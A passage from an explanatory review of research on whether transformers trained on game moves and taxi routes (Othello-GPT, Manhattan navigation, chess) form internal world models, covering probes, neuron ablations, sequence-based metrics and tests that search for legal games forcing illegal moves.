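A tree can predict a neuron's output well but still miss the part that the rest of the network uses. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons, or fixed each at its average response, performance fell sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The network therefore depends on these neurons, and the trees' rules approximate them well enough to replace them.

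They also tested whether individual rules had the specific effects the trees predicted. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines that would make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one line, then compared positions containing that line with positions containing the other. The effects were most distinct on the 48 squares outside the central sixteen, and the results below cover those squares.

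| Result of switching off the neurons for one line | Positions with that line | Positions with the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where it fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Legal-move accuracy afterwards | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed because Singh and colleagues counted an error only when an illegal move ranked among the top K, where K is the number of legal moves. If there are ten legal moves, each starts with a probability of about 10%. One of them can fall to about 1% and still rank above illegal moves with probabilities near zero.

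The damage was selective, as expected from local rules, but incomplete. In about two thirds of positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without the neurons for its line. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found. In some positions, a third line may also have made the move legal.

Another of their experiments tested whether the network stores the board more than once. They trained a linear probe on the sixth layer, where it classified 99.4% of squares correctly, and then removed the directions it used from the layer's activations. A new probe trained on what remained scored 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. The test would miss a copy that only a nonlinear probe could read, but it found no second copy in the layer that a linear probe could read. The many rules therefore seem to contribute to a single shared record of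 the board.

### When the network breaks the rules

*From States to Dynamics* sorts illegal moves into three kinds: a disc on an occupied square, a disc on an empty square that traps nothing, and a move that only the other player could legally make. The team had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games, sampling each move from the network's probabilities. Of these, 885 were legal throughout, or roughly one illegal move in 500. That rate is far higher than the original 0.01%, which counted only top predictions, whereas sampling sometimes picks an illegal move to which the network gave a small probability.

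The paper also plots a probability of illegal play that reaches 7.1% at move 58. According to its appendix, this is the cumulative chance of at least one illegal move up to that point, averaged over games that were still legal. That chance would rise even if every move had the same small risk of being illegal, so the figure doesn't show that 7.1% of late moves are illegal.

To test whether the model's activations reflect rule violations, the team replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one. A linear probe trained on labelled examples from the sixth layer distinguished legal from illegal moves 89% of the time. Given one of each, it rated the illegal move as more likely to be illegal in 94% of pairs. A probe that also had to identify the type of violation was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because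 the game record lists every square that has been played.

The team's unsupervised detector used no examples of illegal moves. If z_t is the list of activations at move t, it measures the distance between one move and the next,

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

and compares this with the usual distance at the same point in legal games. Unusually short steps from the suspect move onwards count as evidence of a violation. This ranked the illegal move as more suspicious in 68% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The figure rose to about 75% when the team first re-expressed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them down into a few active features from a large learned set. Without that step, the best cutoff still flagged 37% of legal moves.

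Because the experimenters inserted these violations, the results show that the probes can detect an illegal move made by someone else from the network's activations. The probes might not detect the network's own mistakes, which could arise because its representation of the board was already wrong.

The same paper offers better evidence that the model updates its internal board by the rules. The team collected 1,000 positions where one legal move flips exactly one disc and another legal move leaves that disc alone. On average, a probe's odds that the disc was "mine" rather than "yours" differed by a factor of about a million between the two moves, and the result is rarely ambiguous, whatever mixture of neurons computes the flip.

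### Heuristics that add up to a sum

General-purpose language models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them on problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers. The team matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns in the numbers. One neuron, for example, responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180.

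Rules this coarse can still produce an exact answer when combined. Suppose one group of neurons boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two conditions leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of relevant rules. However, the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

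Nikankin and colleagues think heuristics would be enough to predict legal moves reliably in board games, but not to do arithmetic reliably. Othello has a fixed board and a finite list of lines, whereas sums can be arbitrarily large. But they tested only numbers up to about 1,000, which the model reads as single tokens, so their results don't show how well the heuristics would work beyond that range.

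Other researchers found an algorithm where Nikankin and colleagues had found a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia, which are also in the earlier study, and a newer Llama model. They found that the models represent a number partly as positions on several dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 units. On a dial with period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T. Turning the dial further by the angle for b gives

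2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T

which is the position of the sum. For 37 + 48, the ten-unit dial goes from 7 to 5, the last digit of 85. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activations with ones reconstructed from the dials and a straight line, they kept most of the original effect on the answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and the evidence was weaker for Llama.

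The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 8 is a heuristic under the first account, and under the second it responds to one position on the ten-unit dial. So finding simple rules in individual neurons doesn't rule out a general method in the layer as a whole.

### From "many heuristics" to "no world model"

If Othello-GPT's heuristics together gave the right board after every legal sequence of moves, the network would represent the same board for any two games that reached the same position. If the later layers also chose moves from that board alone, no test of legal play could distinguish the network from a program that applied the rules. Both would track the state of the board, though they would compute it differently.

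Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires only that the readout from the activations be simple. The part of the network that produces the activations, f₁, can therefore be a bag of heuristics.

The sceptics' best argument is that no experiment has checked every reachable position, and separate rules aren't guaranteed to agree where the training data were thin. A program with the rules of Othello would never make an illegal move, but this network makes one in about 500 random draws, even after training on 20 million games. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* compares the heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, the systems of circles moving on circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the positions of the planets. Epicycles gave mostly accurate predictions but were harder to use and adapt than a modern orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system.

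Mitchell illustrates adaptation with a 10-by-10 board. Someone who knows the rules can play on it at once, but a neuron tied to A4, B4 and C4 doesn't help with new squares. Othello-GPT could not play on the larger board without changes, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. A fairer test would add the tokens and measure how much new training the network needs. The later finding that fine-tuned models recover just enough of the board to list the legal moves also supports the sceptics' view.

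The best reply is that a general rule looks like many local checks when it runs in parallel. A programmer could write the test for a legal move in a few lines, as a loop over squares, directions and lengths. Run in parallel, that loop becomes 1,036 separate checks, and an observer who saw only the checks might conclude that there was no rule. A transformer with eight layers can hardly compute the rule any other way. On this view, a world model of Othello in such a network should involve neurons dedicated to particular squares, and the single board representation they feed is the part that should be called the world model.

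The reply works better for legal moves than for flips. A line detector can be exactly right, since one complete line is enough to make a move legal. But the A4 neuron's output doesn't depend on the colours of B4 and C4, so later layers have to correct its mistakes. Unrolling the flipping rule would not produce such a neuron, although a network without time to replay the game may need provisional guesses.

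### What would separate the two views

If the network relies on separate rules, its errors should cluster in positions with rare patterns, such as a long line that seldom comes up in random games, whereas a general method with some noise should produce errors more evenly across positions. The edits on unreachable boards already favour the general method for legal moves, but they don't test how well the network builds the board, because the experimenters supplied the board themselves.

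The version trained on championship games does worse here. As *From States to Dynamics* notes, Vafa and colleagues found that it may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. This is evidence against consistent tracking of the board, and it is harder to dismiss than an occasional illegal move.

Researchers can't tell from an illegal move alone which part of the network's computation failed. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that a network can represent its environment accurately and still act wrongly because it doesn't use the representation properly. They recommend studying the separate abilities involved instead of asking whether a network has a world model. In Othello, researchers could probe the network's representation of the board just before each illegal move. If the board is wrong, the likely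 cause is the network's rules for flipping discs; otherwise, it is the rules for legal moves.

Switching off neurons is a second test. Damage to one general mechanism should affect all squares and directions, while damage to a local rule should affect only the squares and directions that rule covers. Singh and colleagues found something in between, though closer to local rules. Severe drops in probability were ten times as common for the targeted line as for the other, but the average drop was only twice as large.

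The third test is whether the network reuses the same parts in different places. The A4 neuron is evidence against reuse in the Othello network, but a Llama model seems to reuse neurons for different kinds of arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), switching off 28 neurons in one layer of the model cut its accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. All but one of the neurons that mattered for calculations with months, weekdays or hours were among those 28.

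Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, likewise found a core of neurons that Llama 3 models use for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. Sometimes a model solved a problem in words or code but failed on it in symbols. Copying the core neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of these failures in addition and subtraction. This is weaker evidence of shared computation than it seems, because a probe can already read the answer from the layers where the activations were copied, so the copying may simply have transferred a finished answer.

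There is a little evidence that the network's representation of the Othello board shares structure across squares. The probe in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) combines a code for the square with a code for the colour, instead of learning a direction for every pair. When *From States to Dynamics* compared the two designs, the combined probe read 99.2% of squares correctly with 56,582 weights, and the ordinary probe read 99.4% with 98,304. But an ordinary probe needs only two directions per square to separate three labels, or 65,536 weights, so the combined probe really uses only about 14% fewer. That is much less sharing than one would expect if the network treated all squares alike.

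## Manhattan taxi routes: near-perfect directions from an incoherent street map

In the Othello experiments, researchers looked for a representation of the board inside a network. Vafa and colleagues instead checked whether the sequences a model allows fit a single set of states. They mainly tested transformers trained on written directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. These models almost never name an impossible turn, but a map drawn from their routes looks little like Manhattan.

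Cumulative Connect-4 shows why longer sequences matter. On a tall grid, a player that picks one of the seven columns at random, without looking at the board, nearly always makes a legal move, because nearly all boards allow the same next moves. The boards differ in which longer sequences of moves they allow.

### How sequences tell states apart

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, makes this idea precise and inspired the metrics that Vafa and colleagues propose. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of sequences only if the histories fall into a finite number of groups, each made up of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, so for any two of its states, at least one continuation is valid from one but not the other, though that continuation may be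 long.

In a smaller version of the game, with two columns of three rows, a first disk in column 1 leaves room for two more disks there and three in column 2. A first disk in column 2 leaves room for three in column 1 and two more in column 2. On both boards, either column is a legal next move, and every sequence of two moves is legal. The legal sequences first differ at the third move, since "2, 2, 2" is legal after the history "1" but not after "2".

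Vafa and colleagues use "interior" for the set of continuations that are valid from both states. The boundary contains the continuations that are valid from the first state and become invalid from the second only at their last move. In the small game, the boundary contains ten sequences. Each ends with a third disk in column 2 and includes at most two disks in column 1, as in "2, 2, 2" or "2, 1, 1, 2, 2". For one pair of boards in the seven-column game, boundary sequences are 4 to 30 moves long, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

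Under this standard, two states count as the same if the same sequences of actions are valid from both. In the ring of four rooms, left and right are always allowed, so every sequence is valid from every room and the smallest automaton has a single state. The taxi data don't have this problem because each ride has to end at a named destination.

### Distinction and compression

A language model gives every token some probability, so to apply the theorem, an experimenter has to decide which tokens the model "accepts". Vafa and colleagues normally count a token as accepted if its probability is above 1%, and a sequence as accepted if every token in it is accepted.

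The sequence distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. Let B be the true boundary and D all the continuations that are really valid from the first state only. Let Bₘ and Dₘ be the same sets according to the model. The test gives two scores:

recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B|

precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|

Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's own boundary that reflects a real difference. Suppose a model of the small game accepts every move in every situation, except that it rejects "2, 2, 2" after the history "2". Its boundary contains one sequence, which is correct, so its precision is 1. The true boundary contains ten sequences, so its recall is 0.1. The random player treats all histories alike, so its recall is 0.

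The sequence compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as "1, 2" and "2, 1". The true boundary is then empty, and any continuation that the model accepts after one history but not the other is an error. Precision for a pair of histories is 1 if there are no such continuations and 0 otherwise. The random player gets a perfect score because it accepts every continuation after every history, so a compression score means little without a distinction score.

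### Rides as training data

Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of about 3.4 million Manhattan taxi rides from early 2014 and matched each point to the nearest intersection. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running from one intersection to the next. Each intersection has at most one exit in each of eight compass directions, and usually two in total.

A ride in the training data consists of an origin, a destination, a list of directions such as "N, NW, E", and a token that marks the end. The end token is valid only at the destination. Each state combines the current intersection with the destination, and there are about 21 million states. The taxi records don't include the drivers' actual routes, so the team generated routes in three ways.

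| Training data | How the team made each route | Rides | Tokens | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route from pickup to drop-off | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million weights, 12 layers |
| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest route after adding random traffic to every street, with 50 different traffic patterns | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers |
| Random walks | Random turns from a random start, for 3 to 100 moves | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion weights, 48 layers |

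The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but the team trained them from scratch on rides alone. When tested on pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. For the model trained on shortest paths, 97% of the routes were the shortest.

### High marks on the old tests, low marks on the new ones

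The first two result columns below come from tests like those used on Othello-GPT. One is the share of positions where the model's top prediction is a legal turn, and the other is the accuracy of a linear probe that reads the current intersection from the model's last layer.

| Model | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
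| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for legal turns are rounded, as no model was perfect. The three trained models score almost equally well on these two tests. On the new metrics, the two models trained on efficient routes fail both at telling different states apart and at treating two routes to the same state alike. The random-walk model tells different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treats two routes to the same state differently.

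The compression test is extremely strict, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that the model is wrong about half of Manhattan. For each pair of routes, the team had the model generate 30 complete continuations of the first route, then checked the probability it gave each token when the same continuations followed the second. A pair fails if any token's probability is below 1%. When Beckmann and colleagues reran the test, continuations typically lasted 70 moves or more unless the destination was close. At 70 moves each, 30 continuations involve 2,100 checks, so if the checks were independent, a mismatch on only one turn in 3,000 would fail half the pairs.

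The test needs to be strict because the random-walk model's inconsistencies appear only over longer sequences of moves, as the theorem suggests. When Vafa and colleagues looked at only one move after each pair of routes, the model scored 100% on compression.

### Drawing the implied map

To show what the inconsistencies look like, the team tried to draw a map that fits the random-walk model's routes. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs, had the model generate a route for each, and ran the following algorithm.

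1. Put every intersection in its true place, with no streets.
2. Follow each route turn by turn. If the turn exists in Manhattan, add the real street.
3. If it doesn't, add a false street in the stated direction. Of all the intersections within half a mile, connect it to the one that lets the route continue for the longest.
4. Give up on a route if no street can be added within the limits, which allow each intersection four exits and only one in any direction, or if the route ends in the wrong place.

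The procedure favours the model, since it adds a false street only when the route can't continue without one. The resulting map still has streets labelled northwest that run east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. The algorithm also failed on 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. Looser limits of eight exits and one mile produced maps that were just as incoherent.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether occasional random mistakes could produce such an incoherent map. They took valid routes and changed the direction of one randomly chosen turn in 20% of them, matching the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The map from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the model's map was, so the model's errors are not random slips in writing down correct directions.

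Even with the control, the reconstructed map alone can't show whether the model has a bad map or has a good map but loses track of the taxi's position. If someone changes one turn in a correct route, as in the control, the rest of the route still starts from the true next corner, and a single short false street will often repair it. A model that loses track of the taxi may continue the route from the wrong place, and the algorithm would need long or badly angled streets to fit those turns.

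The random pairs also made the task harder than in training, and the share of valid routes fell from above 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. But the maps were still incoherent when the team drew pairs from the training distribution and used 50,000 routes.

### Detours

An incoherent map should matter most when a route is disrupted. In the detour test, the model generates a route, but at each move the experimenters have a fixed chance of replacing its turn with another legal one. A random detour is any legal turn, and an adversarial detour is the legal turn that the model ranks lowest. The destination always stays reachable. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid, as reported by Vafa and colleagues.

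| Model | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
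| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-paths model seems to have failed on nearly every ride with even one detour. Rides in its held-out data average about 39 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about two thirds of rides would have no detour at all. That is almost exactly the share of rides that stayed valid.

This model was trained only on shortest paths, so it had no examples of recovering from a detour. A driver who could plan a route on a map wouldn't need any. The random-walk model was trained on routes that wandered in every direction, and it could handle rides in which half of all moves were detours.

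### Othello under the same tests

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, and later ran them on chatbots solving seating puzzles. In Othello, the compression test compares two openings that lead to the same board position.

| Othello-GPT version | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% random detours | Valid games, 10% random detours |
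|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The version trained on random games passes the tests, which fits the evidence from probes and edits that it tracks the board. The version trained on championship games fails nearly every compression test and breaks down after a few unexpected moves, although its top prediction is a legal move about 95% of the time.

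In both Othello and Manhattan, models trained on random moves recovered more of the environment than models trained on skilled play or efficient routes. One explanation is that random data covers more of the environment, since random games reach positions that good players avoid and random walks use streets that no efficient route would. Random data also gives a model fewer shortcuts for predicting the next move, because the moves don't follow a sensible plan.

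The random data sets were also much larger, which complicates the comparison. But in Manhattan, quantity can't be the whole explanation, because the random-walk model did far better than the noisy-paths model with the same design and less training. The random-walk model was trained on 4.7 billion tokens in a single pass, while the noisy-paths model went through its data five times, for a total of about 8.4 billion tokens.

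### Unlikely is not the same as impossible

The metrics assume that a model treats a move as invalid if it gives the move a probability below 1%. But a model trained on championship games may give a legal blunder a tiny probability because experts don't play it, even if the model tracks the board correctly. Likewise, a model trained on shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. Low distinction recall for such models may partly reflect how well they imitate their training data.

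Vafa and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the cutoff. These scores are for the random-walk model and come from a smaller sample than those in the main table.

| Cutoff | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low cutoff, the model accepts nearly everything, so it passes the compression test but fails to distinguish states, much like the random Connect-4 player. No cutoff gives perfect scores on all three measures. The team also tried accepting only the top few tokens, or the smallest set of tokens that covers most of the probability. The random-walk model did best overall but never passed on all three measures. With the set that covers 99.9% of the probability, it scored 0.73 on compression and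 1.00 on both distinction measures.

These checks support the ranking of the models and the conclusion that none is perfect, but not any particular figure for how bad the random-walk model is, since its compression score can be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.99. Chess researchers have since avoided the cutoff by searching for legal games after which a model plays an illegal move.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares active neurons instead of probabilities. For two histories that lead to the same state, it measures compression as the overlap in active neurons, which is the number active after both histories divided by the number active after either. For histories that lead to different states, it measures distinction as one minus this overlap. By these measures, transformers that write out intermediate steps recovered the automaton behind simple state-tracking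 problems. But two histories can activate similar neurons and still lead to different outputs, so this evidence about the representation doesn't show that the model behaves consistently.

### When history is informative

The compression test assumes that two routes to the same state should have the same continuations. The same continuations are valid after both routes, but they aren't always equally likely. In the noisy data, each route is the shortest one under a single traffic pattern that holds for the whole ride. If a taxi detoured around an avenue, the avenue was probably slow in that pattern, and the rest of the route will probably avoid it too. A taxi that reached the same corner by that avenue should get a different prediction. A model with a perfect map that predicted these data as well as possible could therefore fail the test whenever this difference moved a turn's probability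 across the 1% threshold. For this reason, the score of 0.05 for the model trained on the noisy data is weak evidence about its map.

The random-walk model's compression failures, by contrast, are real prediction errors. Each move in a random walk depends only on the current location, so once we know where the taxi is, where it will end up and how many moves it has made, knowing its earlier turns doesn't help predict the later ones. The test uses two routes of equal length with the same destination, so an ideal predictor would give every continuation exactly the same probability after both and would pass at any cutoff.

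The metrics also require the environment to be a known finite automaton, so that experimenters can check which continuations are valid. Vafa and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The metrics work for board games and a fixed street map, but not for a city where roads close, or for ordinary prose, where nobody can list the states.

### Longer training and other training targets

The random-walk model went through its data only once and had not finished learning. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers for six passes through the same walks, comparing ordinary next-token training with three alternatives. Multi-token prediction also trains the model to predict tokens further ahead. JTP, a related method, also trains on tokens further ahead, aiming to make the activations a better summary of the past.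 Next-latent prediction adds a small network, needed only during training, that predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. For these predictions to succeed, the activations have to summarise everything about the past that matters for the future, whereas an ordinary transformer can keep looking back at the full list of moves.

| Training target | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
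|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85.0% |
| Several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95.0% |
| Several tokens ahead (JTP) | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87.0% |
| Next token and next activations | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95.0% |

The map reconstructed from the next-latent model has few false streets, and most of them are short. The gain in compression is less certain. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original benchmark code on the released models and measured compression scores of 0.523 for next-token training and 0.556 for next-latent training, compared with 0.524 for the original random-walk model. The newer models made fewer illegal turns, but they are also much smaller than the original, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

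Multi-token prediction does little for models trained on shortest paths. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that predicting eight tokens ahead raised compression precision from 0.108 to 0.114 but lowered distinction precision from 0.357 to 0.293. Their own method also pulls each long-range prediction towards the model's activations when it reaches that point. This raised compression precision to 0.143, still far below that of the random-walk models. With detours at a 1% rate, the share of routes that remained valid rose from 0.692 to 0.733, though most of those routes probably had no detour.

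Zhong and colleagues also explain how training a model to predict several steps ahead can make its internal map less accurate. Suppose the training data contain only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. In a minimal linear model, this also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data, because D leads to E, the correct location two steps after A. On an artificial street network, training to predict four tokens ahead raised the average probability of such illegal shortcuts about sixfold, though only to roughly one in 7,500.

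### A good map and a lost position

In 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the internals of the original models. Contrary to the earlier conclusion, they found an accurate street map inside the model trained on random walks, and they traced that model's errors to failures to track the taxi's position.

Researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in activation space for that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, the direction that best matched the current activations at layer 18 of 48 identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time.

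They then tested whether the model uses these directions. Each test used two intersections, X and T, that are one turn from the same destination but require different turns. With the taxi at X, they subtracted the direction for X and added the one for T. In 93% of 200 such cases, the model's top choice became the turn that leads from T to the destination. This never happened without the edit, and it happened 8% of the time with directions for random intersections. Unlike the Othello edits, this one needed only a single layer.

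To test whether the model also represented streets, the team trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict from the activations which intersection the taxi would reach by turning that way. On intersections left out of training, the probes picked the right one of 4,516 candidates 89.2% of the time.

The errors arise because the directions that represent intersections inside the model overlap. There are thousands of intersections, but most of the variation among their directions fits into 244 dimensions. The signal for the taxi's true position is usually the strongest. When it weakens, the direction for another intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Intersections with the same exits tend to have similar directions, so the model often still chooses a legal turn when it confuses them, which helps explain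 why a test of single turns rarely catches these errors.

The signal is weakest on rides that have lasted a long time and are still far from their destination. Such rides hardly ever occur in the training data, where a typical ride starts nine moves from its destination. In the routes used for the map reconstruction, the typical starting distance was 32 moves. In similar test rides, 5.4% of positions were at least 60 moves into the ride and at least 20 moves from the end, but 57.4% of the rides that failed with an illegal turn did so at such positions.

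Beckmann and colleagues explain the compression failures in the same way. They inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the activations after both routes gave the same, correct intersection. When they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, compression fell from 0.983 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away, though the position at the start of the continuation was correct in 419 of 420 cases. So the test mostly detected errors made later, on the long way to the destination.

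If losing track of position is the cause, supplying the position should help. When the team added the direction for the true intersection after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on adversarial detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. The gains were substantial, but nearly a third of pairs still failed the compression test. Either the added signal was too weak to overcome the interference or something else is also wrong.

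In the terms used earlier, the random-walk model's map is readable and in use, but the model's behaviour is not consistent. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the street network by the sequences a model allows, and by that definition they were right that this model does not recover it. But their reconstructed map poorly represents what the model has stored.

Using the same method on the two models trained on efficient routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-paths model and 17.1% in the noisy-paths model. The street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. Both models represent the compass direction of the destination, and changing that representation steers the taxi. A linear probe trained on the shortest-paths model can still read the position 92.3% of the time, close to the 0.91 that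 Vafa and colleagues reported, but editing along the probe's directions produced the predicted turn in only 20.5% of cases.

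## Chess: searching for legal games that force an illegal move

Researchers have searched for legal chess games after which a model's next move is illegal. Unlike the Manhattan test, this test needs no cutoff.

Whether a chess move is legal can depend on the whole board. Each player starts with sixteen pieces of six types, which move in different ways, and no move may leave the player's own king open to capture. A bishop may be unable to move because it shields the king from a rook on the far side of the board. A model trained only on lists of moves has to infer all this. In the notation that most of these experiments use, a move such as "f1b5" gives the starting and ending squares but not the type of piece.

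### Reading and editing the chessboard

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, 2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games in this notation and tested it without a probe. After 51 to 100 moves of an unfamiliar game, they gave the model a piece's current square and took its top prediction for where the piece would land. The prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could move. The second task is harder partly because the model had learned from players who were trying to win, and the other pieces may have had no sensible move. When trained on only 15,000 games, the model scored 74.0% and 65.5%.

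*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested whether language models trained on chess games represent the board internally. Karvonen trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, which the models read one character at a time. Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece, with accuracies of 99.1% and 99.6%, compared with about 75% on untrained copies. As in Othello, the labels were relative to the player whose turn it was.

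The models also estimated the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% on untrained copies of the models. In games that opened with 20 random moves, the probe classified the players as weak 99.4% of the time. When Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the larger model's activations in such games, the model's score against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. A model trained on human games may therefore play badly from a strange position partly because it predicts what weak players would do.

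To test whether the models use their internal representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece that a model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the model's activations. The record of the game stayed the same. If the edit worked, the model's next moves should be legal on a board without that piece.

| Model | Legal on the edited board, no edit | Legal on the edited board, with edit | Legal on the original board, with edit |
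|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

An edit that merely stopped the model from choosing that piece would also produce much of the rise from about 41%, so the last column is better evidence. At least 6.6% of the larger model's moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto the vacated square. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of its moves could have been of this kind.

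### Soundness and five opponents

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess models for soundness. Let W(s) be the set of valid next steps after a valid history s, and m(s) the step that the model chooses. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every valid history that has a valid continuation. Full recovery of the rules would also require the model to allow every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity don't ask for that, because a result from 1967 shows that learning from valid examples alone can't guarantee it, even for the languages of finite automata. A move that is missing from the examples may be illegal, or it may just not have come up. Soundness is achievable in theory, under reasonable assumptions.

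A sound chess model needs to find only one legal move in each position, so soundness is a weaker property than it seems. Still, it is hard to see how a model could always find one without tracking the board.

In the test, the model plays Black and always makes the move it ranks highest. An opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. The opponent succeeds if the model makes an invalid move or declares the game over when it isn't. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing White's moves.

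- The illegal-move opponent checks, for each legal move, how much probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply. It plays the move for which this probability is highest.
- The board-error opponent plays the move after which a board probe makes the largest error. If the model relies on the board that the probe reads, this should lead to illegal moves.
- The least-expected opponent plays the legal move that the model ranks lowest, as in the adversarial detours in Manhattan.
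- The random opponent picks any legal move.
- The self-play baseline plays the model's own favourite move for White, or its favourite legal one if that move is illegal.

The first opponent looks only one reply ahead. Suppose the model's most likely illegal reply has a probability of 2% after one White move and 30% after another. The opponent plays the second, even if the model's most likely reply is still legal, because that move leads towards positions where the model is less reliable.

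The team trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each model has 12 layers and 86 million weights. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, about 8 million games between Stockfish and other programs, and about 16 million human games from Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

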